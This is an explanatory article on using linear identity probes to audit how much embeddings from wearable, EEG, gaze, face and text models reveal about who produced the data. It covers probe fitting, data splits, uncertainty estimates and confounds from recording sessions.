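# Linear identity probes as a privacy audit of model embeddings, and what their accuracy shows about leakage

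## What an identity probe is and why it serves as a privacy audit

An identity probe is a small classifier that predicts which person a piece of data came from, using only the list of numbers that a larger machine-learning model produced for that data. Researchers report the probe's accuracy as a measure of privacy leakage, meaning information about a person that someone who receives those numbers can obtain but should not have. The method grew out of attempts to understand how neural networks work. By 2026 auditors were applying it to models that process brain signals, eye images and photographs of faces.

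### The wristband case

Suppose a company sells a wristband that recognises what its wearer is doing. An accelerometer in the band records movement, and a neural network called the encoder turns each half-minute of movement into a vector called an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The encoder computes in stages called layers, each working on the output of the one before, and the embedding is the output of the final layer. A much simpler classifier then uses the embedding to label the activity, such as "walking" or "climbing stairs". The company deletes the raw recordings after a week but keeps the embeddings, because they take little space and a future product feature might need them. An employee then asks whether the stored embeddings still reveal who wore the band.

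To test whether embeddings reveal the wearer's identity, an auditor freezes the encoder so that the values it learned in training don't change. The auditor then collects embeddings whose wearers are known, trains a new classifier, called the probe, on some of them to identify the wearer instead of the activity, and counts how often it is right on the rest.

The probe is usually a logistic regression, which learns a constant and one weight per embedding coordinate for each wearer. To classify a new embedding, it multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the products and the constant to get each wearer's score, and picks the wearer with the highest score (softmax turns the scores into probabilities). The probe is linear because every score is a weighted sum. It can learn that a large seventh coordinate suggests a particular wearer, but not that the seventh coordinate matters only when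 the twelfth is negative. Auditors compare the probe's accuracy with chance, which is 1/N for N wearers who contribute equally many samples, or 2% for 50 wearers.

The company is invented, but its methods are ordinary. In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) assembled 18.2 million hours of motion recordings from more than 115,000 people, trained encoders on them, froze the encoders and fitted linear classifiers on top to recognise activities. An identity probe is fitted the same way, but it predicts who the person is instead of what they are doing. Some work on wearables already reports both results. *CFD-HAR* (2026), for example, gives a figure for re-identifying the user next to each figure for recognising the activity.

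Raw movement data can identify people, which is a good reason to probe for identity here. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, cite the WristPrint study, which re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw wrist accelerometry, even without names or other direct identifiers. They warn of reputational, financial and legal harm to participants if someone infers their behaviour or health from such data. The wristband company does not know how much of this identifying information remains in the encoder's embeddings.

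### Who receives embeddings, and what an attacker needs

Organisations often withhold raw recordings and share something derived from them. Large health cohorts, as Xu and colleagues note, often release only the overall magnitude of acceleration and not its three directions, partly to reduce privacy risk. Embeddings can be shared in the same way and are more useful, because one vector can serve many later tasks. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, describes this for EEG, the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. A service may expose EEG embeddings through a programming interface, share them with a partner, or store them to personalise an application later, all without releasing the raw signal. *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (2020) gives the example of a phone that sends text representations to the cloud for grammar correction or translation.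 Frozen image embeddings already power visual search and content-integrity systems, according to *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), but unmeasured identity leakage limits their use on pictures that contain faces.

A trained classifier may extract information from an embedding even though a human viewer cannot interpret it. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, describe the temptation to think that sharing embeddings must be safer than sharing raw data because each is "simply a vector of real numbers". Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, object to the same reasoning about lensless eye cameras, whose measurements do not resemble an eye.

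The attacker in these audits needs only the embeddings, obtained lawfully or not, and labelled samples from known users. There is no need to break into the encoder or reconstruct the recording. The attacker trains a probe on the labelled samples, called enrolment data, exactly as the auditor does. In the wristband case, the attacker could be an insurer that receives embeddings without names and also has a few weeks of named data from policyholders who wear the same band.

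Some of what the attacker needs is easy to get. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, point out that the attacker does not need the encoder's training data, because anyone who can run the encoder can feed it their own labelled text. In Vimalkanth and Mitra's audit, the attacker knew the encoder's architecture but did not have its weights. It had 75 labelled frames of each of 36 people and had to identify the person in another 25 frames of each.

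Song and Raghunathan gave their attacker only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, with between 100 and 800 authors to choose from. They kept the number of labels small on purpose, because with plenty of labels the task becomes ordinary supervised learning rather than an attack. A linear classifier on the embeddings still did better than a network trained on the same raw sentences, counting a guess as correct if the true author was among the top five. An encoder trained on a huge unlabelled corpus has already learned much of what the attacker would otherwise have to learn. This suggests that an embedding can be easier for an attacker to use than the text behind it.

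However, the probe can only return a name on its list. Tai therefore tests identity linkage only where the target person appears in the attacker's reference set, and does not claim to identify anyone outside it. This task is called closed-set identification, which means choosing which of a fixed list of enrolled users a new sample came from. The insurer can look for its own policyholders among the nameless vectors, but if a vector belongs to a stranger, the probe will still return a policyholder's name.

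### From studying networks to auditing them

Researchers first used probes to study the inside of networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer of image networks and found that the error fell with depth. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, it fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it. Their probes were trained to predict the same image classes as the network, but they noted that other labels would work too, and that the general question is whether a given point in the model contains information about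 some chosen factor. In an identity probe, that factor is the user's identity.

By their account, training strongly pushes the final layer to make the task's classes linearly separable, because a linear classifier comes next. The wristband's encoder is trained to separate walking from sitting, not one wearer from another. If a linear probe on the final layer can still identify the wearer, the encoder has kept that information incidentally. Coavoux and colleagues raise the same concern about text models, whose representations may contain private information that is irrelevant to the task.

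Researchers working on text turned to privacy in 2018. Writing gives clues to its author's identity, gender and age, so Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trained representations to obscure such attributes. Coavoux and colleagues set out a procedure that later audits largely follow. They trained the main model, froze it, and then trained an attacker to predict private labels, including the author's gender and age group, from its representations. They measured privacy by the attacker's performance. Song and Raghunathan's authorship test two years later is closer to a present-day identity probe, because its labels identify individual authors.

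The practice is now routine. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) describes a linear probe on a frozen representation as a standard diagnostic for information leakage, although the probe in that study predicts which video a subject was watching, not who the subject was. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) repeats a subject-identity probe at eight depths in each encoder to find where identity emerges.

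Linear probes are practical for auditors because they take relatively little computation to train and the fit is repeatable. In *When Certificates Fail*, an audit of EEG emotion recognition, Bindra (2026) trained logistic regression on all 25,245 training samples but cut the training set to 6,000 for three other kinds of classifier to keep the computation manageable. Training a linear classifier with the standard loss is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a second-best solution, and two auditors with the same embeddings and settings should get the same result. Results can still vary when the encoder is retrained. Bindra's linear score had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points over three random seeds, presumably because each seed produced a different encoder.

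When a probe is small, its accuracy is easier to attribute to the embeddings than to the probe's own learning. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), which tests what web-traffic models reveal about the persona behind the browsing, uses a small probe for this reason, though the probe is a shallow neural network rather than a linear classifier.

A single percentage is also convenient, because it let Vimalkanth and Mitra compare eye images, embeddings, compressed embeddings and gaze estimates on one scale. They define leakage as the probe's accuracy, and add that this figure depends on the attacker, the enrolled people, how the data is divided and exactly what the system discloses, and that it is not a formal privacy bound. An abstract that gives only the percentage leaves out those conditions.

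### From the score to a verdict

People draw two inferences from the score. One runs from a high score to a harm. Bindra's probe named the right person 48.1% of the time among 15 people, against a chance level of 6.7%, on a recording session that the probe had not seen in training. The audit files this under "latent information exfiltration", which by its definition occurs whenever a probe's accuracy on held-out data is far above chance. In ordinary use exfiltration means that somebody has carried data out. The definition mentions a probe and a threshold, and nobody who receives anything. Bindra's own reading of the result is milder than the label, namely that embeddings made for a public task can retain unintended private information. To get from there to a harm one needs at least five further premises:

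1. The score reflects the person and not the session. If each wristband customer recorded everything in one sitting, the tightness of the strap might identify them as well as their gait does.
2. The score comes from the embedding. A flexible enough probe can owe some of its accuracy to its own training, and a cue that is just as plain in the raw data says little about what the encoder did.
3. The question that the probe answers is the one that matters. Picking a wearer from a list of 50 is a different task from deciding whether two nameless recordings share a wearer, or from inferring that a wearer is ill.
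4. The figure translates into risk. An accuracy of 60% could mean that the probe names every wearer correctly three times in five, or that it always names 30 of the 50 and never the other 20.
5. An outsider can get the embedding. If the vectors never leave the band, the insurer has nothing to run its probe on.

If one of these fails, the embeddings may still be unsafe for some other reason. The score has just not shown it.

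The other inference is that a score at chance means the embedding is safe. Coavoux and colleagues write that when the attacker does no better than always guessing the most common label, one may reasonably conclude that the representation does not encode enough to reconstruct the input. Belinkov finds the same reading in the wider probing literature, where researchers take a low score to mean that a property is absent or at least not usable. *C-AAE* (2025), a method for anonymising wearable sensor streams, uses chance as a pass mark, requiring user-recognition accuracy below about 11.1% on one dataset, the chance level for nine people.

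Inferring privacy from a low probe score assumes that no other probe would do better. A high score shows that users can be identified from their embeddings, but a score at chance shows only that one kind of classifier, given one set of enrolment data, failed to identify them. Coavoux and colleagues warned that a single attacker's performance is not sufficient evidence of robustness, though they tested only one type themselves. *NeuroPriv* (2026), a privacy method for wearable EEG, runs several attackers and uses the strongest one's result as its leakage figure. This is a better test, but someone else may have a stronger attacker than any the research team tried.

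## How to run the audit, from embeddings to an accuracy figure

### Choosing the layer and the pooling

Before training an identity probe, an auditor has to decide which vector counts as the embedding. To find out what a recipient could learn, the auditor should probe the vector the recipient would get, which is usually the output of the final layer. Researchers who study a model for other reasons can choose more freely, and their scores depend on the choice. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained logistic probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from every layer of the open chatbot model LLaMa2Chat-13B. Each layer holds 5,120 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). Accuracy generally rose with depth and also varied with the token. Probes on the last token of an added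 sentence, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", reached 94% to 98%, while probes on the last token of the user's own message reached 91% to 96%. These are the best validation scores across all the layers. That is good enough for a prototype dashboard, but the best of several dozen noisy scores is usually a little higher than the same layer would get on fresh data.

Many encoders output one vector for each patch of the input and need a pooling rule to combine them into a single vector. The three EEG encoders in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* each take five seconds of signal. Two average their patch vectors into one vector of 200 numbers, and the third uses a learned weighting to produce one of 512. The researchers kept each encoder's own pooling rule so that they probed the vectors its users normally work with.

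Pooling can also cover a whole day. In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder that produces one vector per minute and averages these in steps into a single 768-number vector for the day. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.94 between two days of the same person and 0.61 between days of different people. This is partly because training rewarded the encoder for making one person's days resemble each other. Averaging several days also improved the linear probes that predicted health traits. Wang and colleagues did not try to identify anyone, but their results suggest that averaging could make identification easier. If the wristband company stores a vector for every half-minute, an attacker can average a day of them, so the audit should test those averages too.

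Averaging does not always help the attacker. When Vimalkanth and Mitra averaged gaze directions over 25 frames, identification fell from 55.7% to 41.8%. One reason may be that 100 frames per person make only four windows of 25, which leaves very few examples for training a probe.

### Splitting and scaling

The auditor runs every recording through the frozen encoder once, stores the embeddings with their users' names, and divides them into training, validation and test parts. Every user must appear in all three, because the probe can only name enrolled users. Researchers applying machine learning to health data commonly hold out whole people instead, to test whether a model works on people it wasn't trained on. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides participants 8:1:1 for most of its EEG tasks. That was not possible for a task about whether one participant's representations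 stay consistent across sessions, so each participant's trials were divided 8:1:1. An identity audit also needs to divide each person's recordings, and the parts should be well separated in time, ideally in different recording sessions.

The auditor next standardises each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the penalty described below would treat coordinates unequally, since a coordinate that varies by thousandths needs a huge weight to have any effect. The means and standard deviations, and anything else learned from data, must come from the training part alone, so that the test samples don't influence the probe they are used to test. For example, the EEG audit clips extreme values at percentiles computed from training data, and Vimalkanth and Mitra fit their dimension reduction only on the attacker's training frames.

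### Fitting the probe

In symbols, the probe's score for user k on an embedding z is

sₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ

where the vector wₖ holds that user's weights, bₖ is the constant, and wₖ · z is the weighted sum of the coordinates. Softmax then gives the probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The sum Σⱼ runs over all users. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

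This example has three users, A, B and C, with two-number embeddings and a probe with no constants. The table gives the probe's trained weights, and the new embedding is z = (0.8, 0.3).

| User | Weights | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1.6 + 0 = 1.60 | 4.95 | 0.83 |
| B | (−1, 1.7) | −0.8 + 0.51 = −0.29 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| C | (−1, −1.7) | −0.8 − 0.51 = −1.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

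The exponentials add up to 5.97, so A has a probability of 4.95 / 5.97 = 0.83, and the probe predicts A. (The three probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) For the embedding (0.3, 0.8), the scores are 0.60, 1.06 and −1.66, and the probe predicts B with a probability of 0.59. The border between A and B is the straight line where the second coordinate is about 1.76 times the first.

Training searches for the weights and constants that make this quantity as small as possible:

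L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ + (λ/2) Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

Here n is the number of training samples, and qᵢ is the probability the probe assigns to sample i's true user. If the embedding (0.8, 0.3) came from A, it contributes −log 0.83, or 0.19. If it came from C, it contributes 3.1, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. The second part is the L2 penalty, where ‖wₖ‖² is the sum of the squared weights for user k, and λ sets how much large weights add to the loss.

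If we double all the weights in the example, the probe still predicts A, but with a probability of 0.97, and the sample's contribution to the loss falls from 0.19 to 0.03. Once a probe classifies every training sample correctly, training could keep lowering the loss this way forever, raising the predicted probabilities without capturing anything new about the users. The penalty prevents this because doubling the weights quadruples the sum of their squares, here from 11.8 to 47.1.

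Many software packages take C, the inverse of the penalty strength, so a large C means a weak penalty. In the common convention, λ equals 1/(nC), where n is the number of training samples. The same C therefore gives a weaker penalty, relative to the average loss, as n grows.

The auditor chooses λ by fitting the probe with several values, say each power of ten from 0.0001 to 10, and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. *From Measurement to Mitigation* likewise chooses all settings for its face-embedding probes on validation data and freezes them before the test. The EEG audit uses fixed settings for the logistic regression that predicts clinical labels. To predict identity, it uses linear discriminant analysis, another linear classifier, whose weights are computed directly from a formula.

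The auditor then runs the chosen probe on the test part only once, because reporting the best of several test results overstates accuracy. For example, if 20 settings each had a true accuracy of 40% and made independent errors, the best score on 900 test samples would average about 43%. Real settings make overlapping errors, so the overstatement is usually smaller.

### Counting correct answers

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test samples for which the probe assigns the highest probability to the true user. It is easy to misread when some users contribute far more data than others. If one wristband wearer supplies 5,100 of 10,000 test windows and 49 others supply 100 each, a probe that always predicts the first wearer scores 51% without using the embedding. Guessing uniformly among the 50 users would score 1/N, or 2%, on average.

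Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of correct answers for each user over all users. A probe that always names the heavy user then gets one user entirely right and the other 49 entirely wrong, and scores 2%. Weighting the training samples so that each user counts equally in the loss has a similar purpose, because favouring the heavy user no longer lowers the loss. *From Measurement to Mitigation* avoids the problem by taking exactly 20 images of every person. Vimalkanth and Mitra's test has 25 frames per person, so top-1 and balanced accuracy are equal.

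Shuffling the users' names and repeating the whole procedure is an easy way to check the chance level. When Bindra did this with 15 people, the linear probe scored 6.6%, almost exactly chance.

Accuracy scores are hard to compare when probes choose among different numbers of people. Bindra's 48.1% among 15 people is about seven times chance. Vimalkanth and Mitra report 38.1% among 36 people for one of their signals, which is lower but nearly fourteen times chance. Dividing by chance doesn't show which result indicates more leakage, since even a perfect probe could reach only 15 times chance with 15 people. To compare two encoders, an auditor should use the same users and the same split for both.

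### How uncertain the figure is

The 38.1% accuracy comes from a small neural network probe on a gaze token, a code for which of 128 ranges a person's gaze direction falls in. If the 900 test results were independent, the standard error would be √(0.381 × 0.619 / 900), or 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from about 35% to 41%. The calculation is the same for a linear probe.

However, the 900 frames come from only 36 people, and someone whose gaze is easy to recognise in one frame is probably easy to recognise in the next. The dependence is especially strong here because the median person used only two of the 128 codes, and a fitted probe always gives the same name for the same code. A typical person's 25 test frames therefore amount to about two separate guesses. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples per user and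 ρ is the correlation between two results from the same user. With 25 samples and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows from 1.6 to 4.6 points. If the probe got each person entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error would be 8.1 points, the same as for 36 independent samples.

In practice the auditor doesn't need to know ρ. The usual method is a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 36 users at random from the 36, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
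2. Take all the test results of each user drawn and compute the accuracy.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The EEG audit resamples whole subjects in this way 2,000 times to estimate how much subjects differ. The method keeps the same fitted probe and list of identities, so it does not show how accuracy would change if the probe had to tell the 36 people apart from a different set of 36 people.

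Vimalkanth and Mitra's published interval, 35.2% to 41.0%, describes how much the probe's average accuracy varied across five training runs with different random seeds. It resembles the naive interval only by coincidence. They note that it leaves out variation between users and between retrained encoders. For logistic regression, whose fit is repeatable, such an interval would have almost no width and would not indicate how well the probe would do on other people.

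Accuracy can vary much more between users than between seeds. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) reports accuracy for each of 15 people, though for detecting stress rather than identity. Mean accuracy was 87.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points over seeds, while individual users ranged from 69.8% to almost 100%. The spread across users implies a standard error of about 2.3 points for the mean, four times the standard deviation over seeds. Recruiting more people would reduce this error, but recording more data from the same 15 would not reduce it much.

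Retraining the encoder matters when the claim is about a kind of model rather than one set of weights. Vimalkanth and Mitra trained one compressed gaze encoder three times, and identification accuracy was 78.6%, 75.4% and 78.5%. Bindra's three runs varied far more, and treating them as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 66%. That interval is far above chance but much too wide to rank the encoder against another. Bindra's sign-flip test also cannot produce a one-sided p-value below 1/8, because three runs allow only eight combinations of signs. Bindra therefore calls the privacy results descriptive.

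### How much data the probe needs

A linear probe for 36 users on Vimalkanth and Mitra's 192-number embedding has 6,948 weights and constants to fit, and their attacker has only 2,700 labelled frames. Such a probe can overfit, meaning it matches the training samples using chance patterns that don't recur in new samples. A linear probe in d dimensions can fit any assignment of names to d + 1 training samples, even a random one, unless the samples happen to line up in a special way. Perfect training accuracy therefore proves very little when the embeddings are long and the samples are few.

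*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified setting in which linear regression uses m dimensions of a pretrained representation and n labelled samples. Training error is zero once m exceeds n. The error on new data includes a noise term multiplied by min(γ, 1) / |γ − 1|, where γ = m/n. This multiplier is 0.11 with one dimension for every ten samples and 9 with nine for every ten, and it grows without limit as m approaches n. Once m exceeds n, the multiplier falls again, reaching 1 at two dimensions per sample, but the regression then misses part of the signal because it has too few samples to estimate every direction. These formulas are for regression without a penalty, so they show the general pattern but are unsuitable for forecasting a probe's accuracy.

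They also found that the most compressed representation worked best when unlabelled data were plentiful and labels were scarce. An attacker with few samples per user might therefore do better by shortening the embeddings first. In the gaze audit, shortening them from 192 numbers to eight only reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 93.2%.

For a privacy audit, the more dangerous error is a low score caused only by too little enrolment data. *Before the Choice* (2026) probed a language model's 5,376-number activations and included a positive control, a target used to check that the probe could detect what it should. The control scored 0.394 with about 218 training examples, 0.621 with 421, and 0.752 with 852. Someone who stopped at 218 would have greatly underestimated how easily the information could be recovered.

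Too little data can reverse the result of a comparison. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) predicted how well balanced a computer-generated human figure would be, using either a linear probe on 512 numbers from inside the model or a simple rule with one input. The rule was better with 52 training prompts, but the probe was better with 100. Ghorbani's small pilot study had given the wrong result for this reason, and he concludes that a lead is evidence about the model only if it persists as data grows.

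An auditor can check for this by refitting the probe on, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples per user and plotting the test accuracy. If the curve is still rising at the right-hand end, the score describes this amount of enrolment data, and an attacker with more would probably do better. Where it levels off varies a good deal:

- Lu and colleagues cap their linear probes at 40 samples per person per class, after checking where the variance of the results settled. Yet on their test of consistency across sessions, the task closest to identification, scores kept rising as they added training data.
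- *AccLock* (2026), a system that recognises people by their heartbeat through an accelerometer in the ear, kept both kinds of error below 10% with more than 22 registration samples and reached about 3% with 80. Thirty samples take roughly two minutes to record.
- *From Measurement to Mitigation* tested the image encoder CLIP with 1, 4 and 16 labelled images per person, measuring how many same-person pairs a strict matching rule accepted. On one set of faces the rate went from 16.4% to 19.7% and 19.8%. On another it went from 3.5% to 10.0% and 14.1%, still climbing.

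Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to replace such trial and error with a rule. They compare two probes or two encoders in a pilot and take half the difference in accuracy as the tolerable error. They then use a bound from learning theory to calculate n, the number of training samples needed. Except with a small probability δ, the fitted probe's accuracy is within √(2 log(2F/δ) / n) of the best possible, where F is the number of different probes the computer can represent. For a 4,096-number embedding and a margin of five points, they get about 40,000 samples.

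This figure comes from miscounting the possible probes. Each weight can take 2³² values, and Zhu and colleagues multiply 2³² by the number of weights to get F. Since the weights vary independently, F should be 2³² raised to the power of the number of weights. With the correct count, even their example of 65,536 training samples gives a margin of more than 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing, so a useful sample size has to come from experiments.

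Their experiments are useful even without the bound. They simulated how often a statistical test would detect a difference between two probing results, aiming for at least 80% of the time. A test set of 256 sentences was enough to distinguish the language model BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text. Distinguishing BERT from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, took 4,096 sentences on a verb-tense task. On a task about swapped words, about 16,400 sentences were too few to distinguish logistic regression from a small neural network. An identity audit with 900 correlated test samples can easily show accuracy above a chance level of 3%, but it is unlikely to show that one encoder leaks two points less than another.

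Adding users makes the accuracy estimate steadier but the task harder. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (2025) used logistic regression to identify up to 15,000 people from their wrist movements, and accuracy fell substantially as the number of people grew. The full analysis would take an ordinary computer an estimated 21 hours with three minutes of data per person and nine days with thirty minutes.

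## Whether the probe recognises the person or the recording session

Even a carefully computed accuracy can mislead if all of a person's samples come from one sitting. Suppose every wristband customer records for an hour on a single afternoon. One wears the band tight, another wears it loose, and a third spends the hour on a train. These conditions persist throughout the recording and differ between customers, so a probe can use them to identify the wearer without learning anything about how that person moves. In camera recordings, the lighting, background and camera position can identify people in the same way.

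When each person is recorded in only one session, the label for the person is also the label for the session. The probe can lower its training loss equally well by learning to recognise either one, and more data from the same sessions cannot show which it has learned. Only recording the same people again under new conditions can distinguish the two.

Many studies record each person in only one session. *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026) notes that most studies of identification from the heart's electrical signal still enrol and test people within one session and report excellent results. According to *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), this is also standard for EEG, although it overstates real-world accuracy because electrode placement, skin conductivity and fatigue change between sessions. *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed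 existing datasets of people walking and found only three with more than one session.

### Five ways to divide the recordings

The split determines how much the test samples have in common with the enrolment samples. The table lists the splits from least to most strict.

| Split | Where the test samples come from | What they still share with the enrolment samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random moments throughout each recording | Almost everything, down to the same few seconds |
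| Contiguous blocks | One unbroken stretch of each recording | The sitting, and a few moments at the border |
| Blocks with a gap | A stretch well away from the enrolment data | Whatever stays constant during the sitting |
| Separate sessions | A recording from another occasion | The device, and often the room |
| Separate devices or sites | Different hardware or another place | The person, and the software that processes the data |

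A random split makes the test very easy. If an auditor puts a random 80% of the half-minute wristband windows into enrolment, about 96% of the test windows come immediately before or after an enrolment window. The wearer was probably doing the same thing in both, so the probe only has to match the test window to a nearly identical one.

Blocks remove most of these near-copies, but the probe may still be tested on a recording it trained on. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* puts each subject's five-second windows in order, cuts them into five blocks and tests on each block in turn. Where a subject has several recordings, the blocks cross the boundaries between them, and this is presented as a test of whether identity is stable across sessions. But one of the datasets has three minutes of rest and one minute of mental arithmetic per subject, or about 48 windows. Each block has nine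 or ten windows and the shorter recording has 12, so no block can hold a whole recording. The probe therefore always trains on other windows from the recordings it is tested on.

The strictest split is difficult to arrange because most people own one device. *PhysioTRACE* (2026), a method for testing whether models of physiological signals rely on how the data were recorded, points out that a site or device label also carries information about who was recorded. If 50 people wear five models of wristband, ten people to each model, a probe that recognises only the model can score 10%, five times chance. If each band has its own small calibration error, the probe might recognise all 50 bands. New sessions on the same bands would not expose this, so the wearers would have to swap bands.

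### The lensless gaze audit

Vimalkanth and Mitra's audit shows how much an auditor can learn without a second session. They simulated a lensless camera, which has a patterned mask in place of a lens and records a blur that a person cannot recognise as an eye. They took eye images from the public OpenEDS dataset, blurred each one with the same mask pattern and added noise. Because everyone got the same pattern, the pattern could not identify anyone by itself. The attacker also knew the pattern, so the audit doesn't cover cameras whose mask is a secret key.

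They trained a gaze-estimating encoder on 288 people and ran the identity attack on 36 others. Each of the 36 had 100 frames in order, which they cut into four blocks of 25. Three blocks enrolled the attacker and the fourth tested it, with a chance level of 2.8%. They then trained a separate probe for each kind of data that the system might store or send. These are the results for their main probe, a small neural network:

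| What the recipient gets | Size | Identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original eye image | 3,072 numbers | 97.7% |
| Lensless measurement | 3,072 numbers | 96.7% |
| Encoder's embedding | 192 numbers | 94.3% |
| The embedding reduced to its eight main directions of variation | 8 numbers | 93.2% |
| Eight-number gaze layer trained on the same frozen encoder | 8 numbers | 91.8% |
| Eight-number layer of a separately trained gaze model | 8 numbers | 78.6% |
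| Estimated gaze direction | 3 numbers | 72.6% |
| Rounding error left after coding the gaze direction | 3 numbers | 62.1% |
| Gaze token | one of 128 codes | 38.1% |

The blur that hides the eye from a human viewer lowered the attacker's accuracy by one percentage point. A linear probe still reached 96.6% with a different mask pattern, so the result was not specific to one mask. Short vectors can also reveal identity, since accuracy was above 90% in two rows with eight-number vectors.

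How the model was trained mattered more than its size. The separately trained eight-number layer leaked less and estimated gaze about as well as the full model, with an average error of 6.90 degrees compared with 7.14 for the full model. Replacing the exact gaze direction with a token almost halved identification and raised the gaze error by only 0.29 degrees. A system that sends tokens but logs the rounding errors loses much of this protection, because the token and its rounding error together restore the exact direction. Even from the rounding errors alone, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified 81.3% of frames, though a linear probe identified only 34.1%.

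All of these accuracies could depend on the recording session. Vimalkanth and Mitra split the lensless measurements in three ways. Accuracy was 99.7% with a random split, 96.7% with contiguous blocks and 91.5% with the largest possible gap between enrolment and test frames. Part of the random-split score therefore came from moments that the enrolment and test sets shared. The drop from 96.7% to 91.5% is harder to interpret, because leaving a gap usually means discarding frames, and a probe may do worse simply because it has less enrolment data. Even 91.5% is far above chance, but nobody removed and refitted the headset between enrolment and test in any of the three splits.

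The audit's most important caution is that a much cruder attack, using no detail of the iris or eyelids, can identify people almost as well as one using the full image. Vimalkanth and Mitra reduced each original image to six numbers describing where the crop was centred and how bright and how varied its pixels were. These numbers alone were enough to identify the person 95.5% of the time, within about two points of the full image's score.

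They then tried to remove these cues from the lensless measurement. They fitted a linear regression on the enrolment frames alone to predict each of the measurement's 3,072 numbers from the six cues, then subtracted the predictions and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 95.1%. For the original images it fell from 97.7% to 96.2%, and for the embedding from 94.3% to 93.8%.

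It is tempting to conclude from the 95.5% that the probe recognises crop position and brightness, or from the 95.1% that it recognises the eye after all. Neither conclusion follows. The six-number result shows that a probe could score this highly from simple cues, but not that the probes on the full data relied on them. The regression result shows that the measurement contains enough other information to identify people, but that information need not come from the eye. There are at least two other places it could come from:

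- **The same cues in another form.** Linear regression removes only straight-line effects. When an eye sits slightly further to the left in the crop, a pixel at the edge of the pupil can jump from dark to light, and a straight line describes that poorly. Some information about crop position probably survived the subtraction.
- **Other features of the sitting.** Six numbers cannot describe everything about how a headset sat that day. Its tilt, or a reflection on the eye, could also identify the wearer.

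The six numbers may also reflect lasting traits of the person. Where an eye appears in the crop depends partly on the shape of the face under the headset, and brightness may depend partly on the skin. So the regression may have removed some information about the person as well as about the session.

Together, the two results show redundancy, meaning that two sets of cues are each enough to identify someone, so removing either one barely changes the score. When Vimalkanth and Mitra gave a probe both the six cues and the cleaned measurement, it reached 96.4%, less than a percentage point higher than with the cues alone.

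The gaze outputs have the same problem. People could be identified 76.4% of the time even from the true gaze directions, with no model involved. The pattern of tokens differed almost four times as much between people as between the two halves of one person's recording. Both halves come from the same sitting, so this difference could reflect either a lasting habit of looking or where each person happened to look that day.

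Vimalkanth and Mitra also tested verification, deciding whether two samples come from the same person. They set the decision threshold on 12 people and applied it to the other 24. The embedding's equal-error rate, the error rate when false accepts and false rejects are equally common, was 2.6%. The recording session is a confound here too, even with new people, because each person's samples still come from one sitting.

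OpenEDS stores each person's frames in order but does not identify separate sessions. As Vimalkanth and Mitra acknowledge, the audit therefore cannot show whether the probe's 94.3% accuracy would hold after someone takes the headset off and puts it back on.

### What happens when people come back

Todt and colleagues recorded 199 people walking through a laboratory in November 2024, using eight kinds of sensor at once. In February and March 2025, 64 of them came back at least once. They trained full recognition systems on the sensor data rather than probes on frozen embeddings, but tested the systems both within a session and on a later one. The table gives one system for each of five sensors, all recording from about hip height.

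| Sensor | Same session | Held-out session |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| Lidar | 100.0% | 74.5% |
| Video | 100.0% | 58.6% |
| Radar | 83.4% | 1.4% |
| WiFi signal measurements | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Guessing among 199 names would score about 0.5%, so the WiFi system went from near-perfect to useless. A WiFi signal changes with anything in the room that reflects radio waves. The system had presumably learned to recognise the state of the room and equipment during each person's visit, which was enough to pick the right name when each person had visited only once.

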